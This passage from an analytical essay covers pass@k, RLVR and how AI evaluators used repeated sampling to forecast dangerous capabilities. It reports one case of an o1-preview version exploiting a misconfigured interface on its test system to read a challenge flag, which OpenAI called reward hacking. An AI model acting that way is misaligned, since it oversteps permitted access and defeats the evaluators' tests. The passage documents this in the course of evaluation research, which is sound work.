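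Some apparent losses are probably due to chance. On 16 of the 33 problems that DeepScaleR lost, the base model had succeeded only once in 128 attempts, so it might easily have scored zero in a second run. But chance does not explain every loss. ProRL lost 22 problems in an earlier test with a lower token limit, and 13 of them remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts.

### Similar gains without training

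If much of RLVR's benefit comes from concentrating probability, a different way of sampling might have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw answers from a base model as if each complete answer's probability had been raised to a power. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time.

Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time, which leads to ten equally likely answers, and with token B 40% of the time, which always leads to the same answer. Squaring the token probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives A 69%. Doing the same with the probabilities of complete answers gives B 82%, because each answer that starts with A has a probability of only 6%. The second method can therefore avoid a likely first token whose probability is split among many answers.

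There are too many possible answers to calculate these probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du use Markov chain Monte Carlo. This standard technique repeatedly proposes changes to an answer and accepts or rejects them according to how probable the result is. Their method needs no training, answer key or second model, and its accuracy on a single submitted answer was about as high as that of a leading RLVR method, and sometimes higher.

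This is stronger evidence of latent capability than a high pass@k, which depends on an oracle to find the right sample, because the base model's own probabilities were enough to identify many correct answers. The method takes much more computation per answer than ordinary sampling, and later papers such as *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) have tried to focus that computation on the points where the model is most uncertain. The method also helps little where the base model strongly prefers a wrong answer.

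### Using pass@k as the reward

Standard RLVR rewards each sample separately, so it gives a model no credit for trying different approaches. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) proposes rewarding a set of k samples if at least one is correct. The paper reports that this made the model's answers more varied and that the variety helped it perform better on single attempts.

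Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is useful for diagnosis but unsuitable as a training target. For one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its rate of change with p is:

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

Training on pass@k therefore pushes the model in the same direction on each problem as training on pass@1, but weights the problems differently. For k = 8, the weight is about 7.5 when p is 0.01 and 0.06 when p is 0.5, so hard problems have much more influence than half-solved ones. When no sample succeeds, reweighting doesn't help because there is no correct answer to reinforce, so Yu recommends methods that explicitly encourage exploration. The two papers are compatible if reweighting preserves variety on problems the model sometimes solves, while problems it never solves need something else, such as the teacher's solutions in the curriculum experiment.

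### Scale and the remaining disagreement

These experiments were all far smaller than the training runs at frontier laboratories, which train much larger models for longer and on a wider range of tasks. Cheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run took about three days on 160 processors, and Yang's own training runs lasted 100 updates. Frontier laboratories rarely publish pass@k curves from before and after RLVR.

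Longer training could make the base model's pass@k a poor guide to what the model can eventually solve. As in Wang and colleagues' five-step problem, moderate gains on each step can turn a rare success on the whole problem into a common one. A model could learn the steps from easier problems and then start to solve harder ones it couldn't learn from before. However, pass@256 fell during Yue and colleagues' training run, and NVIDIA's longer runs eventually stalled.

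Model size may matter as much as the length of training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter model and reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached 72.6%. The smaller model could evidently learn much more than reinforcement learning had brought out. R1, the larger model, had developed its reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, so the method seems to have worked better on it.

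Researchers who disagree about whether RLVR teaches skills that the base model lacked still agree that it makes many rare successes common, and that this accounts for much of the improvement in mathematics and code. Finite sampling can't fully settle the disagreement. Zhai and colleagues define an expanded capability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of samples. But if all 64 samples fail, that shows only that the success probability is probably below 4.7%, and 256 failures lower that limit to 1.2%. A problem with a success probability just below either limit could fail every sample in the evaluation and still give RLVR an occasional success to reinforce.

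*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends reporting pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability. A developer who reports only the rise in pass@1 cannot show whether training has widened or narrowed the range of problems the model can solve.

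## Earlier pass@k scores compared with later pass@1 scores

If training makes rare successes common, then a score that one model reaches with many samples should be a score that some later model reaches with one. Results since 2021 allow a rough test of this forecast:

| Benchmark | Earlier score with many samples | Later score with fewer samples | Time between | Same problems and rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
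| HumanEval | Codex, 72.3% with 100 samples (July 2021) | Gemini Ultra, 74.4% with one (December 2023) | 29 months | Yes |
| Codeforces contests | AlphaCode, 25% with a million samples (system announced February 2022) | AlphaCode 2, about 25% with about 100 (December 2023) | 22 months | Ten submissions for both, but no single-sample score |
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi, 362 points with 10,000 submissions per problem (September 2024) | o3, 396 points with 50 submissions from 1,024 samples (February 2025) | 5 months | Same problems, but no single-sample score |
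| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 56% of Lite with 250 attempts (July 2024) | Claude Opus 4.8, 85% of Verified (2026) | Unknown | No, different sets of issues |
| ARC-AGI | GPT-4o, 43% with 2,048 programs per task (mid-2024) | o3, 75.7% with 6 samples per task (December 2024) | 6 months | Different methods, and no single-sample score |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3, original version | GPT-5, 46% with 32 runs (October 2025) | GPT-5.4 Pro, 50% with one run (first half of 2026) | Under 8 months | Same problems, possibly different tools |

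The later score is higher or about equal in every row, but only the HumanEval and FrontierMath rows compare many attempts with a single attempt at the same problems. The later models also differed from the earlier ones in many ways besides reliability.

### HumanEval

In March 2023, OpenAI reported a pass@1 score of 67.0% for GPT-4, close to Codex's 72.3%. Google's Gemini Ultra exceeded Codex's score that December. Both models predate o1, so their scores are more likely due to larger models and more training data than to RLVR.

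Google did not build Gemini from Codex, and the two models may have solved different exercises, so the matching scores are weak evidence that Codex's rare successes and Gemini's common ones came from the same skill. Contamination (test problems appearing in the training data) could also have raised Gemini's score, since HumanEval had been public for more than two years. It was probably not the main cause, because Gemini Ultra scored 74.9% on similar exercises that Google had written and kept off the web.

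### Programming contests

Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from 12 recent Codeforces contests. With a million samples and at most ten submissions per problem, it solved 43%, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. It needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode.

That 10,000-fold reduction in samples probably came mostly from a model that wrote correct programs more often, rather than from better selection. AlphaCode 2 did have a new scoring model, which picked the most promising program from each of the ten largest clusters. But the example tests removed about 95% of its programs, so out of 100 samples about five would survive on average, few enough for the system to submit them all.

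The cause of the model's improvement is less clear. Google DeepMind replaced the base model with Gemini Pro and fine-tuned it on about 15,000 problems with 30 million human-written programs, then on a second, higher-quality set. It credited Gemini with most of the improvement but did not publish separate tests of each change. Its report also does not describe any check for contamination.

OpenAI's results at the 2024 IOI come closer to comparing models from a single line. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes o1-ioi, which OpenAI made by continuing o1's reinforcement learning on programming problems. It competed under the same rules as the human contestants, with 50 submissions per problem and ten hours in total. It scored 213 out of 600 points, close to the median. If its 50 submissions per problem had been chosen at random, it would have scored 156 points on average.

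When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The selection method had therefore gained 57 of the 206 points (28%) between random choice and submitting everything.

Five months later, OpenAI reported 395.64 points for o3 on the same problems with 50 submissions. The improvement most likely came from more reinforcement learning. Contamination is unlikely, because the contest took place after o3's training cutoff and OpenAI did not find the problems when it searched the training data. But OpenAI also used newer data for o3, and the paper does not isolate the effect of each difference between the models.

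The paper's Codeforces ratings help to separate training from selection:

| System | Rating | Share of competitors outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full selection method | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

Selecting from many samples raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2214. o3 then scored 2724 without that hand-built method. An evaluator who knew the 2214 rating would have predicted o3's rating better than one who knew only the 1807, but would still have guessed too low.

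Repeated sampling remained common in contests after o3. In October 2025 Samadi and colleagues reached the gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, by generating and clustering large numbers of programs. The system in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used up to 50 rounds of 40 candidates on each subtask, or 2,000 programs. It also showed the model the judges' verdicts from earlier rounds, so later samples were not independent. None of these results shows when a single sample reached o1-ioi's 362 points.

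### SWE-bench and ARC-AGI

The SWE-bench row doesn't show when pass@1 matched the earlier pass@k score either. Brown and colleagues reached 56% with 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite, but developers have mostly reported later scores on SWE-bench Verified. Human reviewers screened Verified to remove issues with unclear descriptions or tests that rejected correct patches, which would tend to raise scores even if models had not improved.

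The number of attempts is also unclear in some reports. In OpenAI's tests, an early version of o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on Verified, but every model had five tries to produce a patch. The tools also differed. OpenAI ran o1-preview through Agentless, an outside system for fixing software issues, because it had not trained that model to edit files or run code. Current single-attempt scores on Verified are so far above 56% that models have very probably passed 56% on Lite as well.

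In each ARC-AGI puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt reported reaching 50% on the public test set with GPT-4o, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He had the model write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and chose among them by running them on the example pairs. A version with 2,048 programs per puzzle scored 43% on the leaderboard of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

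GPT-4o reached only about 5% without this method, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Sampling explains only part of the difference, because Greenblatt's prompts also included examples of careful step-by-step reasoning, and he had GPT-4o revise some of its programs. He reported that such additions substantially improved on sampling 8,000 programs alone. But the additions were modest and the model itself was unchanged, so the result is good evidence of latent capability in GPT-4o.

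When o1 appeared that September, ARC Prize compared its results to Greenblatt's, since in both cases accuracy rose by a similar amount each time computation was multiplied by the same factor. In December, o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles, so practice on the format may also have contributed to the gain. Greenblatt's score correctly suggested that language models could do much better on ARC-AGI, but o3 did not use Greenblatt's method of writing thousands of programs and testing them on the examples.

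### The FrontierMath ceiling

FrontierMath consists of several hundred problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Guessing hardly helps, because most answers are large whole numbers or complicated expressions.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used repeated runs to estimate how much of the benchmark was within reach of the models of the day. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the share of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 that two systems solved at least once:

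| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 27% | 34% | 40% | 45% | 49% | – |

Each doubling of the number of attempts raised the score by less than the one before. Epoch AI extrapolated from this pattern and estimated that GPT-5's score would level off below 50%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and all 1,000 attempts failed.

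Epoch AI then combined these results with every other run it had, 127 in total. Together the models solved 165 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI guessed that unlimited further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might add 7 percentage points and the remaining models might add 6, which gave a ceiling of 70%. It meant this to be a generous estimate, since it assumed the two groups would solve entirely different additional problems.

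Scores passed 70% within eight months. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put the best score at 94% by September. Todd doesn't name the tiers, but his figure of 40% for the end of 2025 must refer to Tiers 1–3, because the record on Tier 4 was at most 31% around then.

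The scores cover the same tiers but use different answer keys. When Epoch AI discussed the ceiling, it had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems. An audit then found far more, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, also from Epoch AI, lists 123 corrected problems and 5 removed ones out of 300. Fable 5's 87% is a score on the corrected version. Todd's 94% almost certainly is too, since a model could hardly score so high against a key with that many errors. On the original version, GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 50% in 2026, below the 57% that earlier models had collectively solved.

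The audit left 172 of the 300 problems (also 57%) unchanged. If these were largely the problems that models had already solved by October 2025, then together those models had solved nearly every sound problem, and the 70% ceiling mostly reflected faulty questions and answers. The equal percentages could be a coincidence, because a model can sometimes get credit on a flawed problem. But some of GPT-5's 1,000 extra failures may be due to wrong official answers, since repeated sampling can't distinguish those from problems that are too hard for the model.

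Even with a perfect answer key, the ceiling would have applied only to existing models. Epoch AI gives an example similar to Wang and colleagues' five-step problem, but with ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. GPT-5 would probably fail all 132 attempts, while a successor that got each step right 90% of the time would have a 35% chance of solving the problem in one attempt. A successor can also learn a skill that its predecessor lacked entirely, as Codex seems to have done with programming.

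### Whether later models solved the same problems

On any benchmark that models eventually master, single-attempt scores will pass every earlier pass@k score. A better test, which Epoch AI proposed in October 2025, is to check which problems the later models solve. Gains on problems that some model had already solved once would represent better reliability, while gains on problems that no model had solved would represent new capability.

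According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, models had solved 13 of the 48 private problems at least once before GPT-5.2 Pro was tested. In a single run, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 but only 4 of the other 35. An earlier success on a problem, even by a different model, was therefore a strong sign that GPT-5.2 Pro would solve it.

Among these cases, this is the best evidence that rare successes predict common ones later. It doesn't prove that the earlier models had the skill, because problems that models solve occasionally are probably easier than problems they never solve, and a new model that learned everything from scratch would also tend to solve the easier ones first. Pass@k would then still be useful for ranking problems by difficulty, whatever caused the later improvement.

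Later models also solved problems that no earlier run had solved. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems had been solved at least once in any run. Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version, or about 36 of 41 private problems. Epoch AI had corrected at most 12 of those, so Fable 5 solved at least 24 unchanged problems. At most 20 of those 24 had been solved before, so at least four were newly solved and did not depend on a corrected answer.

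Some of these gains may come more from tools and settings than from training. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in Epoch AI's 2025 comparison with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system did. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one new Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about and that let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI also increased the text limit per problem tenfold in November 2025, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In separate runs, GPT-5 had scored 25% under the old limit and 29% under the higher one, though some of that difference could be noise.

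Contamination is possible because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has many of the solutions. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Fable 5's high scores are further evidence against contamination as the main cause, since Anthropic developed that model and OpenAI had exclusive access to the solutions.

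### A direction without dates

Pass@k was not clearly a better forecast than extending the trend in single-attempt scores. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. GPT-5, released that month, later solved 46% of Tiers 1–3 problems at least once in 32 runs. A forecast that single-attempt scores would reach 46% by the end of 2026 would have been closer than Todd's, though still too low.

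Todd blames his error partly on expecting the fast progress of 2024 and early 2025 to slow down. He also says he failed to see that going from 2% to 4% is as large a step on a logarithmic scale as going from 10% to 20%. These are mistakes in extending a trend, and others extended the same trend more successfully. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

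In October 2025, Epoch AI combined a trend projection with results from repeated runs. It projected that the score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. This seemed believable because models had already solved 57% of the problems between them, so a model that became reliable on those problems would be most of the way there. By June, the score had reached 87% on the corrected version, while the record on the original version was 50%, so whether the projection was too low or too high depends on which answer key is used.

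The number of samples behind an earlier score doesn't indicate how long later models will take to match it with fewer attempts. It took 29 months for a model to match Codex's 100-sample score with a single sample. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples to match a score that had required a million 22 months earlier, and o3 passed o1-ioi's 10,000-submission score after five months. The wait depends on how quickly developers improve their models, which can't be inferred by sampling from the current one. It also depends on the target, since a later model may pass a score by a small margin or a large one.

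The choice of cases also probably makes the forecast look more reliable than it is, because they come from benchmarks that became well known and that developers worked hard to improve on. A fair count would include benchmarks on which a high pass@k came from guessing or weak tests and pass@1 stayed low for years.

A developer can forecast somewhat better than an outsider. When OpenAI forecast GPT-4's HumanEval results from those of smaller models, it knew how much computation it planned to use and when the training run would end, both of which an outside evaluator would have had to guess.

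## What evaluators did before and after reasoning models

Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, also need to forecast what other people could get a model to do. Once a model is released or stolen, others can prompt it better, give it tools, train it further or let it try many times. Repeated sampling can show evaluators that a model is closer to an ability than its single attempts suggest. In the 14 months before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, several groups tried to quantify this evidence and set rules based on it.

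### Extra attempts measured in training compute

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), published by Epoch AI, estimated how much extra compute per answer could make up for less training. On most language tasks, it expected 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer to replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. Where solutions are easy to check, as with formal proofs or programs that come with tests, 100,000 to a million times as much could replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

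The second estimate of how much training compute could be replaced by sampling more answers was made with little confidence, because it relied partly on extending AlphaCode's pass@k results well beyond the range of the data. The tradeoff was much smaller when measured by AlphaCode's score with ten submissions, which depends on an actual method for selecting answers. Using about 28 times as much compute per answer reduced training compute by a factor of ten, but samples beyond that point didn't help.

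Later data on reasoning models roughly fits the estimate for ordinary tasks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models at a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach that score instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many. (MIRI, an AI safety research institute, gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but the token counts don't support that.)

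Villalobos and Atkinson advised evaluators to use these techniques to anticipate which capabilities would later become widely available. Companies with millions of users have a reason to keep each answer cheap, but they could be running much more capable versions privately, for example to speed up their own AI research. The summary table has no estimate for chain of thought, the technique o1 would use at length. Villalobos and Atkinson had found little data on how its benefits grow with more computation, and they noted that developers usually either used it or didn't, rather than varying the amount.

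*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared a wider range of improvements using a measure called compute-equivalent gain. A technique's gain is how many times as much training compute a model from the same family would need to reach the same score without the technique. For example, Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier's gain was more than 26.

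| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions, GSM8K | More than 26 | 200 times |
| Step-by-step verifier instead of a final-answer verifier, MATH | About 8 | Unchanged |
| Six changes to AlphaCode | About 6 | Less than double |
| AlphaCode with a million samples instead of 1,000 | More than 100 | 1,000 times |
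| Minerva's extra training plus majority voting, two mathematics benchmarks | More than 2,000 | More than 64 times |

The third row is weak evidence about selection because five of its six techniques changed how AlphaCode was trained or prompted, although Davidson and colleagues describe all six as ways of choosing which programs to submit. The sixth, clustering, slightly lowered the score at the 1,000 samples they used. The last row also combines voting with training on mathematical text, which took about 10% as much compute as the original training. All these gains apply to particular benchmarks, and a gain can be large simply because additional training does little for that benchmark.

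The survey by Davidson and colleagues included an early relative of RLVR. A model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, an interpreter checked the solutions, and researchers fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. The fine-tuning took about 0.04% of the original training compute and achieved a gain of more than 22. Davidson and colleagues expected further progress from better ways of generating training data. They thought voting and best-of-n might be one-time gains, because there might not be a much better way to choose among samples. They were right about training data, but selection had more room to improve than they expected. Later verifiers that reasoned before judging did much better than voting on some hard problems.

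### Anthropic's one-in-ten rule

Davidson and colleagues concluded that evaluators should treat a measured capability as a lower limit and leave a safety buffer. Developers would add safeguards before a model reached the capability level that worried them, so that later improvements would not take it past that level unprotected. One way to create this buffer is to lower the success rate required to pass a task.

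In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training if a model became dangerous before the matching security measures were ready. One set of tests measured whether a model could act on its own, using tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic listed five provisional examples, including writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines.

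A year before o1, Anthropic used pass@10 to forecast what models could do with further improvement. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the model reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate "can likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate".

The table shows how the rule would work with five tasks, if the model had the same chance of success on every attempt:

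| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of passing one task | Chance of passing at least three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

The rule usually detects a model that succeeds one time in ten, but almost never one that succeeds one time in a hundred, even though RLVR can often reinforce successes that rare. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computation per attempt, roughly the cost of a human expert for eight hours. Reliably finding a 1-in-100 success takes about 300 attempts, which could have cost up to $300,000 per task, or $1.5 million for all five.

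The policy also had a buffer measured in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as computation. Anthropic planned to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to set them to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of concern. In the worst case, a model could fall just short of the threshold in one test and have its effective compute grow fourfold before the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 for anything the tests had missed. Most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey had gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

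The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which planned from the start to use the best available elicitation in its tests and to repeat them every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Its definition of a dangerous model covered anything the model could do after further training that cost less than 1% of the original training. This is similar to the Codex paper's idea of latent capability, but with a cost limit. Large-scale reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI used for o1 could exceed that limit, in which case the definition would not have covered the capabilities it brought out.

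### METR's case for average scores

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for catastrophic risks, advised Anthropic on its policy when METR was still called ARC Evals. But METR's March 2024 example protocol for testing autonomous models used the average success rate over several runs (METR, 2024).

METR had two objections to asking whether a model succeeds at least once. The first was that the result depends too much on luck, as the 5% row of the table shows. A model could reach the threshold in one round of tests and miss it in the next, and a developer could rerun the tests until it got the result it wanted. The second was that METR's tasks were mostly routine steps that a model would have to do reliably to gather resources and resist being shut down. A model with a 10% success rate on each of 24 such steps would complete them all about once in 10^24 attempts. With a 90% success rate,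 it would complete them all about 8% of the time.

The protocol groups tasks into levels by how long they take people, with each level about four times as long as the one before. It adds up the levels' average success rates to get L, then converts L into a time horizon of 4^L/60 hours. Raising the success rate at one level from 0% to 10% lengthens the horizon by only 15%, whereas counting that 10% as a pass would make the horizon four times as long.

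METR agreed that an ideal score would probably give more weight to an increase from 0% to 10% than to one from 70% to 80%, but said this would make the score more complicated and harder to interpret. For tasks such as building a bioweapon, where one success among many attempts could be enough, it suggested giving the model about ten times the usual budget. The model could then decide whether to make parallel attempts, retry after failures or use the whole budget for one long attempt.

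The choice between the two measures depends partly on the threat. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post with advice for AI laboratories, recommends allowing many attempts where an attacker could make them, as in coding. In other cases, it recommends either many attempts or a weaker method such as best-of-n. An average is a reasonable measure of what an agent can do today in a long chain of tasks, but a poor forecast of what it could do after training that raises success rates from 10% to 90%. METR intended evaluators to account for such improvements separately, by adjusting the score before comparing it with a danger threshold.

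### How much elicitation could add

To make that adjustment, evaluators needed to know which failures a developer could easily fix. In guidelines published with the protocol, METR (2024) divided failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works across tasks. For example, a model might refuse a request on ethical grounds or submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. Evaluators should repair these or count the run as a success.
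- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce them on practice tasks, but let any that appear in the final test stand.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. A model that checks every step may run out of budget, for example. Evaluators can choose to treat these as either of the other two kinds.

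Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should end by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. METR suggested checking the first statement by having another team try to improve the performance, and the second by comparing the projected performance with what agents later achieve. It described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

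Reasoning models fit awkwardly into this scheme. It classes a failure to check work as spurious and bad reasoning as a real failure, but OpenAI trained o1 to do better at both. The guidelines also treat any success on very hard tasks as a possible sign of lucky guessing. That check is sensible, but an evaluator who stops there could dismiss the rare successes that are early evidence of a capability. METR recognised the wider problem and warned in its March protocol that evaluators might miss a technique that improved a model's reasoning "across the board", because the model's pattern of failures would not point to such a technique.

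METR (2024) measured the effect of elicitation on GPT-4 by testing several agents on 195 tasks, including fixing servers, writing small programs and answering hard science questions. The base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30% by the June 2023 version. METR then raised it to 38% by adding better prompts and tools, along with a reward model that chose among eight possible actions at every step.

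The last eight points were not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it competently as an agent. But METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which did not offer reinforcement learning, so the experiment could not show what a laboratory with full access might achieve. METR expected considerable room for improvement. OpenAI's own training had added 25 points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

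### How OpenAI tested o1

The system card that OpenAI (2024) published on 12 September 2024 describes its safety tests of o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. It used repeated attempts in several ways:

| Test | Attempts per task | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 12 | At least one success |
| Coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews | 1 and 128 | At least one success |
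| Multiple-choice questions on biology and AI research | 32 | The most common answer |
| Software issues in SWE-bench Verified | 5 | Success within five tries |
| Three computer tasks related to biology | 10 | The share of successful runs |

OpenAI justified the 128 attempts on the interview questions by noting that they include unit tests. A user could run every sample and submit only one that passed. Hacking challenges also have a practical check, because the aim is to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Villalobos and Atkinson had named hacking as an important task where answers might be easy to verify.

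With 12 attempts, a nearly finished version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of the school-level hacking challenges, none of the college-level ones and 2.5% of the professional ones. The final version solved 43.0%, 0% and 7.3%. OpenAI attributes the higher scores on professional challenges than on college ones to a larger and more varied professional set and to shortcuts that the organisers had not foreseen. OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk as low. Like Anthropic's ten tries, 12 attempts would usually miss rare successes. If o1-preview had a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it would have had only an 11% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts.

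A passing score can be hard to interpret. In one challenge, a bug kept the program that o1-preview was supposed to attack from starting. The model, a version without the final safety training, found a misconfigured control interface on the testing system, used it to start a new copy of the program and read the flag from the logs. OpenAI called this reward hacking, meaning that the model met the goal in a way the test's designers did not intend. The model showed a skill that matters for security, though not the one the challenge was meant to test.

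The results for the biology tasks are labelled pass@10, but they give the share of ten runs that succeeded. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o scored 10% on a task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. That means one run in ten succeeded, which is enough to solve the task by the usual meaning of pass@10 and to pass it under Anthropic's 2023 rule. OpenAI concluded from the whole set of results that models could not yet automate such work.

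OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini as medium risks for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These were the models' highest risk ratings, and they did not come from repeated attempts. In one biology test, specialists compared the models' answers with those of human experts, and judged o1-preview's more accurate 72% of the time and GPT-4o's 52% of the time. The test used versions of the models without the final safety training. Measuring pass@100 on such questions would require experts to read a hundred long answers to each.

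### METR's two weeks with o1

METR tested o1 before its release, and the results depended heavily on elicitation. METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini two days later and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It finished on 9 September, after two weeks in total and six days with o1-preview. In its protocol, METR had allowed about a month for an evaluation and described a month of unsuccessful elicitation as only moderately good evidence that no one else could easily do better.

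In METR's standard agent program, o1-preview did worse than the best public models. It had trouble using tools and responding to feedback, but seemed better than them at making plans and writing code in one step. METR then adapted the program so that o1-preview could advise other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. With these changes, the agent did about as well as the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so an evaluator who used the standard program for every model would have underestimated o1-preview in particular.

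METR reported that neither o1-mini nor o1-preview outperformed the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities. Only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect basic limits of the model. METR expected more computation per task or a small amount of fine-tuning to improve the results.

These findings are some evidence against the idea that o1 suddenly overturned earlier evaluations. o1 did much better than GPT-4o in programming contests, but METR's agent tasks also required skills that OpenAI had not specifically trained, such as using tools to edit files and run code. It was harder to get o1 to succeed on those tasks, and METR had little time to try.

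### Reporting since o1

That December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes at the time, published a joint report on their pre-release tests of another version of o1. The tests included agent tasks in software and AI development.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, now uses a success rate of 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR records how long each task takes human experts, then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

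This choice avoids much of the noise that METR disliked in at-least-once scores, but the headline figure leaves out much longer tasks that the model sometimes completes. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures), a model that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete nine-hour tasks one time in ten. Anthropic's old rule would usually have counted those nine-hour tasks as passed. Also reporting the length at which the curve crosses 10% would show how long a task the model can occasionally complete, as well as how reliable it is, although this estimate would depend more on the assumed shape of the curve.

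Anthropic has also changed its policy several times. The second version took effect in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1-preview. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, took effect on 2 April 2026. It is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and provides for outside review. The ten tries and the sixfold buffer come from the 2023 version, not the current one.

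Calculating how large a margin should be has proved difficult. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel built on Davidson and colleagues' survey and offered forecasts that could inform risk assessments and company policies. They described the work as preparation for experiments and warned that it contained a lot of guesswork. Even with a good forecast of compute-equivalent gain, evaluators would still have to work out what that gain meant for a particular danger.

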